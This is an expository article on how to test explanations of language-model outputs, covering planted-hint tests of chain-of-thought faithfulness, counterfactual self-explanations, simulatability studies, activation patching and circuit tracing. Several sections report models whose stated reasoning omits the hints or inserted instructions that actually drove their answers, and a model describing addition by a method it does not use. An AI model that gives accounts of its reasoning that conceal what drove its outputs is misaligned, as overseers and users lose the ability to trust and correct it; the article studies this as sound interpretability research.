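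The argument therefore shows that self-explanations are not guaranteed to be accurate, but it doesn't establish how often they are. There is some reason to expect low accuracy. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that learning to predict text rewards a model for knowledge of the outside world, and that common forms of later training never reward it for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation.

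### Planting a hint

To check a model's self-explanation, a researcher needs to know the real cause of the output, so she plants one. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), the 2023 paper drew wide attention by showing that models interpret evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seem fixed in advance.

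Most of these experiments examine the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Unlike a reason given afterwards, this text can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer partly from it. It may still leave out whatever tipped the balance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
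2. Choose one of the other options at random and add a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Ask again, and keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The score is the share of these cases in which it does.

For each question, *Lie to Me* (2026) used six kinds of hint that all pointed to the same wrong answer. One was a statement that the model had already given that answer. Another was a block of metadata, labelled as an answer key, that contained the answer, and a third was a claim that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. The researchers also reordered the options so that the wrong answer always came first, which added no text that the model could quote.

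Step 3 is weaker than it looks if the researcher runs each prompt only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of this kind overlook randomness, which affects explanations as well as answers. Suppose a model answers a two-option question with A in 70 percent of runs and B in 30 percent, whether or not it sees a hint. If the researcher always hints at the option the model did not pick the first time, every change of answer will look like an effect of the hint. The answer will change in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent of trials, and in all of them, reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate. Always taking the most probable token removes most of the error, and measuring the behaviour rate with and without the hint shows how much remains.

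Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, do better on these tests than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans, found that seven models without such training rarely mentioned the hint. The reasoning models mentioned it more often, but the rate varied widely with the kind of hint.

Someone who reads only the final answer may see none of this, because reasoning models write their reasoning in a separate section that many chatbots hide. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open model and looked for mentions of the hint in both the reasoning and the final answer.

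| Where the text mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and visible answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of cases, while the visible answer mentioned it in about 33 percent. A developer who can read the reasoning is therefore much better placed to spot the hint's influence than a customer who sees only the reply.

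These figures come from a keyword search, but a model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided its answer. For example, "The professor suggests C, but I should check" contains the keyword. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) used an even looser rule, counting phrases such as "note that" and "I see that", which might appear in reasoning about anything. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* used a second model to judge the reasoning, because keyword checks can mislead when the text mentions a hint that had no influence on it. *Lie to Me* also worded its hints differently from an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025). A twenty-point difference between two studies may therefore reflect the hints or the counting rule and have little to do with the models.

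*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims in its subtitle that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This could happen if the professor's opinion led a model to look harder at option C and find a good argument for it. Reasoning that gave only the argument would be incomplete, but the argument could still have helped to produce the answer. The omission still matters for a prompt-based account, because the model would have answered differently without the hint and readers could not learn this from the reasoning.

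Some causes of an output arise after the prompt, in the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave out an expected item. For example, one told it to avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. As the title indicates, these insertions affected the outputs and the models did not disclose the influence. Editing only the prompt would not have revealed the cause either, since the prompt did not contain it.

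### Training models to report the hint

Hase and Potts tried to train a model to give more faithful reasoning. They ran the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning from the first run and predicted the answer in the second. If the prediction was right, they trained the model on that reasoning. If it was wrong, the model rewrote its reasoning until the simulator predicted correctly, and they trained it on the new version. This penalises reasoning that omits a decisive hint or attributes the answer to a hint that made no difference.

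In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned her opinion in its reasoning and then defended "no" by arguing that taking a donut is a minor matter. After training, it wrote that it would normally answer yes but would adjust its response to fit her view. A keyword search might count both texts as acknowledging the hint, but a reader can tell only from the second what the model would have answered without the hint.

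In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected only 12 percent of the cases in which a planted hint changed the answer. After training, it detected 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. A model that had merely learned to blame every hint would have caused many more false alarms. Even before training, describing the test to a model in its prompt made its reasoning noticeably more informative, which suggests that models can partly identify a decisive hint when asked in the right way.

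On ordinary questions, the simulator had to predict the model's answer to a related question, such as one about a different substance or one that replaced "most" with "least". Its accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Some of this gain did not come from the reasoning, so Hase and Potts also ran a simulator that saw only the model's first answer. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the sentence task and from 1.5 to 3 on questions about justice. On two other datasets, prediction improved because the model's answers became more consistent. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it did not improve.

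The training also generalised poorly in other ways. Training on hints did not help with ordinary questions, and training on ordinary questions did not help with hints. On a combined measure of detection and false alarms, where 100 is perfect, scores rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an option, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one. The shop's clearance line is an ordinary instruction, unlike a planted hint, so the results on ordinary questions are probably the better guide to the kettle case.

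### Asking what would have changed the answer

The staff could also ask the model which change to the prompt would have led it to grant the refund. Researchers call the reply a self-generated counterfactual. It is easy to test by making the change, giving the model the new prompt in a fresh conversation and seeing whether it grants the refund. If it does, the counterfactual is valid.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights on six datasets. Validity depended heavily on the task. When the models edited film reviews to reverse their own verdict on the sentiment, 42 to 99 percent of the edits were valid, compared with only 0 to 13 percent when they edited arithmetic problems to produce a given new answer.

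One arithmetic problem described a box of sweets weighing 16 pounds. A Llama model solved it correctly, and the researchers asked it to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the new problem in a fresh conversation, it answered 26. A failure like this could reflect poor arithmetic as much as poor self-knowledge, since the model has to work backwards from 25 to find the edit. The film reviews avoid this difficulty, but success on them may not show self-knowledge, because a model can usually reverse the sentiment of a review by knowing what "terrible" means.

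The researchers also tested the edits in the same conversation that produced them. On the arithmetic problems, the validity of one Mistral model's edits rose from 0 to 86 percent. The target number was now in the prompt, so the model could repeat it without solving the problem. A customer who asks a chatbot for a counterfactual and then checks it in the same chat may be similarly misled. On film reviews, however, the validity of a DeepSeek model's edits fell from 92 to 54 percent.

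Validity alone is a low standard. In the kettle case, the model might answer that it would have given a refund for a full-price kettle bought yesterday by a customer who sent three photographs. This may well be true, but the staff would still not know which of the changes mattered. Mayne and colleagues also measured minimality, which requires the edit to be no larger than necessary. Minimality is usually impossible to measure, because nobody can try every possible edit to a text, so they used three small prediction tasks about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each had two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, which let them run each model on every input and find the smallest edit that changed its answer.

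Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. They first asked for any edit that would change the answer, then for the smallest such edit.

| Result | Asked for any edit | Asked for the smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits on the income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Exact smallest edit found, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
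| Average overshoot of o3's valid edits on the three tasks, as a share of the full range | 16%, 42% and 50% | 2%, 1% and 2% |

When the size of an edit was not limited, the models chose edits that were almost certain to change their predictions. For example, o3 was asked how a house would have to differ for the model to predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46 percent of cases, it returned the largest house in the dataset, with every feature at its maximum. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, the models usually changed too little.

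Mayne and colleagues ruled out randomness and errors in calculating distances as the main causes of the failed edits. 91.4 percent of one model's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the original task, and the reasoning models calculated distances almost perfectly in a separate test. In 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, the researchers found no attempt to predict its own answers. The model wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21 to 23 percent.

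*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), by Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, reports more encouraging results for large models. It tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 to more than 70 billion weights, on film reviews and on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence. The main results of the earlier study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues fit the newer finding, since the larger model of a family had the higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons, although they wrote that smaller models tended to do better.

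Kalyvas and colleagues call the share of successful edits "faithfulness", a weaker sense of the word than a report of what drove the output. A larger model knows more about language, so it is better at rewriting a review to sound negative to any reader, which requires no knowledge of itself. But the point at which a model starts to predict an income above $50,000 is specific to that model, and on such tasks Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between general ability and success. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when they asked models to identify the key evidence before editing it, the edits looked more like human reasoning but changed the model's answer less often.

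### Predicting the model's answers

Hint and minimal-edit tests are demanding, and a self-explanation that fails them may still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that hint tests only work on models that follow hints, which newer models do less often. They instead measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

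They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, short descriptions of people or situations and asked for a yes/no judgement with an explanation. The descriptions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

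gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 percent. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 percent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A score of 100 percent was impossible because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For one Qwen model with a gain of 36 percent, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78 percent.

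Although explanations helped on average, between 5 and 15 percent of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it followed a principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The gain from explanations was lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6 percent, and highest on diabetes, at 43 percent.

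These predictors were models, and people may get less from an explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) reports a study in which 28 participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a yes/no follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then did the same with GPT-4's explanation also shown.

Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. This is weak evidence that explanations help, though Hong and Roth count it in favor. If the roughly 700 predictions in each condition are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so chance could easily account for the gain. Participants also saw the explanation only on their second attempt, and a second attempt may improve accuracy even without an explanation. Confidence rose far more than accuracy, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point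 scale. A customer who reads a chatbot's reasons may therefore feel much surer of how it will behave without being noticeably better at predicting it.

Hong and Roth ran the same test with models as predictors. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. These gains differed from the human result, which is a reason for caution about any study that uses models in place of people. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time.

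The participants' notes show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that participants could apply to the follow-up question. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. In cases like this, a plausible detail could lead people to give up a correct first guess.

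### Prediction without the cause

An explanation can help people predict a model's output without identifying what caused it. Suppose the shop's model refuses refunds whenever the word "final" appears in the prompt, but explains its refusals by citing the policy on clearance goods. If the shop mentions final sales only when goods are on clearance, anyone who believes the explanation will predict every refusal correctly. They will go wrong only when the word appears without clearance goods or the reverse, for example when a customer returning full-price goods writes "this is my final message". Similarly, Woodward's barometer predicts storms well until someone nails the dial in place.

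A 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues suggests that much of the gain in prediction is of this kind. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to how the first reached its answer, yet its explanations produced 88 to 95 percent as much gain as the originals. Most of the benefit therefore came from something any capable model could supply, such as a sensible account of why a patient with those symptoms might have heart disease. The researchers attribute the small remaining advantage to self-knowledge, but that claim needs separate tests.

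A faithful explanation can also have a measured gain of zero. If the model correctly cites the clearance line to the developer who wrote it, she may predict the model's answers no better than before, because she already expected the line to have that effect.

The result also depends on which questions the observer has to predict. Hong and Roth made their follow-up questions in seven ways, some using language models and others using fixed rules, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding background facts.

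| How the researchers made the follow-up question | Human accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversing an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adding background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replacing a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changing a quantity word such as "all" | 82% | 84% |

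With 100 predictions in each cell, none of these gains is clearly different from zero, but the differences in difficulty are large. When people can predict 82 percent of answers by assuming that the model will repeat itself, an explanation has little room to improve their predictions.

Questions can also be too distant from the original. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues (2023), in which a model's explanation for why a hummingbird outweighs a pea is that the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation does not provide. To keep the questions close, Mayne and colleagues used real cases that differed from the original in at most two features. Hase and Potts chose questions on which the model and the simulator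 gave different answers, so that the simulator could not succeed just by giving its own answer.

The most useful questions for testing a prompt-based explanation are those where the model's self-explanation and its rivals predict different results. The shop model's self-explanation cited the missing photograph, while the first investigator blamed the clearance line. The developer can write one prompt that keeps the clearance line and includes a photograph, and another that has neither. If the missing photograph causes the refusals, they should become rare with the first prompt and stay common with the second. If the clearance line causes them, the reverse should happen.

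## Experiments on the model's internals

Suppose the developer runs both prompts and finds that the refusals depend on the clearance line, whether or not there is a photograph. She has found a cause but still doesn't know how it leads to a refusal. The model may be applying a rule about refunds, reacting to the word "final", or treating the prompt like a transcript from a strict shop.

A mechanistic explanation would identify the process that produced the output. Researchers look for one by changing a model's activations during a run, which requires access to its weights. The shop doesn't have that access, but the company that trained the model does, and so does anyone who downloads an open model.

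### Copying an activation from one run to another

A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates the activations at every token's position. In activation patching, an experimenter copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the feature of interest, such as "The kettle is a clearance item" and "The kettle is a standard item". They should have the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up.
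2. Run the clearance prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the standard prompt and record a measure of the output, such as the score of the first token of a refusal minus the score of the first token of a refund offer.
4. Run the standard prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
5. Calculate how much of the difference between the two prompts the copied activations carried over:

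share = (patched − standard) / (clearance − standard)

6. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If the measure is 3 for the clearance prompt, −2 for the standard prompt and 2 after the patch, the share is 4/5, or 80 percent. The copied activations then carry most of the information that makes the model treat the two kettles differently.

Patching the changed word before the first layer is the same as editing the prompt. Patching at later layers tests points further along the path from prompt to output. If a patch at the word "clearance" works in layer 3 but not in layer 20, while a patch at the last token works only in layer 20, attention must have moved the information from "clearance" to the last token between those layers.

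Copying an activation from the clearance run into the standard run tests whether it is enough to produce the refusal, while copying from the standard run into the clearance run tests whether the refusal depends on the activation being replaced. If the model carries the same information in two places, replacing the activation in only one of them may have no effect, just as deleting only one of the two delivery instructions had no effect.

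Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made a similar swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt would not show which it did, because the answer would change to "Sacramento" either way.

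The researchers instead left "Dallas" in the prompt, suppressed the activity that represented Texas, and added the activity that had represented California in the Oakland run. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not pass through Texas. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

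A patched run can combine activations that no real prompt would produce together. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Critics of one method argued that its interventions might activate dormant pathways, which play no part in normal runs. Its defenders replied that the resulting explanations still allowed people to predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to control the model, but it doesn't help the shop's staff find out what happened in an ordinary run.

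### Tracing features and circuits

To swap Texas for California, the researchers first had to find the activity that represented each state. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable. Williams and colleagues warn that people also use "feature" for the property of the input that such a pattern represents, which causes confusion. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features, that together produce a behaviour.

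Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic's researchers trace circuits:

1. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the layers of neurons in the model. Training penalises it for differing from the original and for having many features active at once. People can often label the resulting features by reading the texts that activate them.
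2. They substitute the transcoder for those layers to make a "replacement model". For the prompt under study, they add an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original, and they copy the original's attention patterns.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection between them.
4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output, and group similar features by hand.
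5. They test the result by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose a "clearance sale" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a "refuse" feature, so it contributes 2. A "damaged goods" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of weight −0.2 to the same feature, so it contributes −0.6. Together they add 1.4 to the input of the "refuse" feature.

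An attribution graph maps these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For example, a small model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected where the model attended. Editing the prompt avoids this problem because removing "National" also removes its effect on attention.

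A circuit can still explain things that a prompt edit does not. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find such a person, but it correctly answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan. Comparing the prompts shows that the name made the difference. The graphs suggest that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and that features for familiar names suppress it. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

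This mechanism would also explain some invented answers. If a name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, the model may answer even when it lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer.

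Some tests gave less support. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and many effects appeared only when the researchers changed features far beyond their normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

### The clock and the pizza

Nobody knows the whole mechanism of a language model, so it is hard to show that two models reach the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for such a case in small networks that learned to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours.

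The networks they studied most closely represent each number as a point on a circle. In the clock algorithm, which is the rotation that earlier researchers had found, a network adds the angles of the two points. In the pizza algorithm, it takes the midpoint between the two points and works out which slice of the circle contains it. For two numbers a and b and a possible answer c, the scores are:

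clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the simplest case, w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer, but the pizza score shrinks when a and b are far apart on the circle. Two sums that equal 7 on a twelve-hour clock show the difference.

| Sum | Clock score for 7 | Lead over 8 | Pizza score for 7 | Lead over 8 |
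|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

If the numbers are exactly opposite, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so every answer has a pizza score of zero. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks with different designs. In the one they classified as pizza, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula for about 75 percent. When they kept only three of the pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 91.4 percent, whereas the clock network still got every sum right with three.

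Both intact networks get all 3,481 possible sums right, so their answers alone cannot distinguish them. The difference between them would matter if an engineer compressed the networks or added noise, because the pizza network should then fail first on numbers that are nearly opposite. The networks' scores can help distinguish them, since the pizza network's scores fall as the numbers move apart. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for behavioural "signatures" like this one.

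Nobody can test a language model on every prompt. The mechanism therefore matters to people who have to predict how the model will behave on prompts they haven't tried.

Researchers now dispute whether clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that in both kinds of network, the inputs to each group of related neurons formed the same disc, as expected of a pizza network. After studying hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite low-level differences, both kinds carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem,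 a way of identifying a number from its remainders.

These results weaken the best-known example, but they do not show that every network uses the same mechanism. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also tested a design that places the representations of the two numbers side by side instead of adding them. This design formed a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut, rather than a disc. They count the two shapes as the same family because flattening the torus can give the disc.

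*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including the one by Zhong and colleagues. Yet only 34 percent of the one-layer networks in that study passed its strict test for circles. Others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. The number of mechanisms depends partly on how abstractly one describes them.

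### How one model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "calc: 36+59=" with "95", and found that it unexpectedly used two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and that promotes answers ending in 5. Together, the paths gave 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

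They then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph did not show it. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features, after considering that the different wording might have led to a different method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

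The model's explanation was partly right, because the traced circuit does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. Because the graph has error terms, carrying could have taken place without appearing in it, though the estimate of the sum's size makes carrying unnecessary.

Editing the prompt would have revealed little of this, because every correct method gives 96 when 59 becomes 60. Wrong answers might reveal more. A model that failed to carry would give an answer ten too low, and only for sums that need carrying, whereas one that estimated poorly could also give an answer ten too high.

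The same last-digit feature was active in texts that do not look like addition. In a list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The graph included features for a journal founded around 1960, which combined with the volume number to give 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The founding date came from the model's training, so searching only the prompt for the numbers behind the answer would not have found it.

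These examples are some of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In a test on a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. They excluded tokens that the original model predicted easily, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. Both figures come from early 2025 and may not hold for other models or methods.

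### What makes a mechanistic explanation valid

By the mechanist standard that Williams and colleagues adopt, a list of features that are active during refusals is not an explanation, because some of them may have no effect and the list does not show how the rest work together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out four requirements:

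- Model-level: it explains the network itself.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, such as activations, and not to a convenient fiction.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives the steps by which causes lead to the output.
- Falsifiable: an experiment could show that it is wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. The school method of carrying the 1 has behavioural faithfulness wherever the model adds correctly, but it seems to lack explanatory faithfulness.

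The claim "the clearance line raised the refusal rate" is causal and falsifiable, but it is not a mechanistic explanation by these requirements. It becomes part of one if researchers find the activations that the line changes and show that the refusal depends on them.

### When several circuits fit

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a model's behaviour has a single underlying explanation, which an ideal account would match. Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

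The first search found 85 parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. These had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each in terms of logical steps, or 45,543 in total.

They then started from candidate algorithms for computing XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first". They took two such algorithms and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. As in activation patching, they changed those neurons to see whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 different arrangements altogether.

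The problem was worse in larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

One reply is that a circuit that can do a job alone is not necessarily the one that does it in the full network, so some of the 85 circuits may go unused there. Méloux and colleagues accept that stricter criteria could help, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out each component. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit is enough, because a single extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

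Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network. They note that researchers can find a few broad features or many narrow ones in the same activity, depending on the settings they choose. Their view is reasonable when two accounts describe a network at different levels of detail. It is less convincing as a response to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the type of simplification the same and still found conflicting accounts.

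Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept the XOR results and still hold that only one explanation is true, since existing tests may fail to identify it. A developer may not need to identify it if every explanation that passes the tests makes the same predictions about the cases she cares about.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, while a language model handles countless prompts, and this wider range of inputs might rule out many of the competing circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

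This kind of uncertainty is less of a problem for a prompt-based account. If removing the clearance line reduces refusals from 70 percent to 6 percent, that result holds whichever circuit carries out the computation. But the uncertainty matters again when the developer wants to predict what the model will do with a very different prompt.

### Errors and overwhelming detail

Another objection to attribution graphs is that they describe a replacement model. Adding the error terms makes this model's output on the chosen prompt match the original model's exactly, but the two may still compute that output differently. The error terms also can't be interpreted, so one of them could hide an important step.

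Anthropic's researchers reply that they test their graphs on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests are weaker than they look, because the procedure holds early activations at chosen values, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects will appear. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

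A more accurate graph may be harder to understand. Lindsey and colleagues say that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms would need an overwhelmingly large causal graph, and that their own diagrams are simplified and partly subjective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond with a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which states that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. Networks trained on modular addition offer it some support, since researchers can describe them in a few formulas, but the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku offers less because many prompts gave no satisfying result.

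Holtzman and Tan object that research on internals has so far mostly confirmed existing hypotheses, while prompting has revealed abilities that nobody was looking for. Lindsey and colleagues say many of their findings surprised them. The two paths for addition are a plausible example, because few people would have guessed them from the model's correct answers. But the researchers did not write down their expectations beforehand, and they call their judgement subjective.

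## Direct comparisons of prompt evidence and internal evidence

*Would this change your answer?* compares prompting with research on internals by trying both on the same behaviours. It uses a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in which AI agents found surprising outputs and edited the prompts to explain those outputs. This produced thousands of questions with known answers. The paper then tests whether tools that read a model's activations help another AI agent answer those questions.

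### Finding and testing surprising outputs

CHIVE has four steps:

1. Sample. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, rates how unexpected the responses are on a scale from 1 to 5. A prompt goes forward if it scores at least 3 and the behaviour appears in at least 30 percent of its responses. The screener also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour.
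3. Investigate. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples new responses each time. A separate model answers the yes/no question for every response, which gives a behaviour rate for each edit.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 for their tests.

The yes/no question never changes, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour to suit its results. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, including $0.75 for five opinions from the judge. A lighter version with 10 responses per prompt, fewer edits and one opinion cost about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study, but a shop could afford to investigate one chatbot's refusals this way.

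### A misread function

A user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum(max, min) function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min". If "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, as if "max" were the upper limit.

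Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b".

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original names, "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
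| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what each parameter does | 73% |
| Gemma asked to find bugs | 43% |

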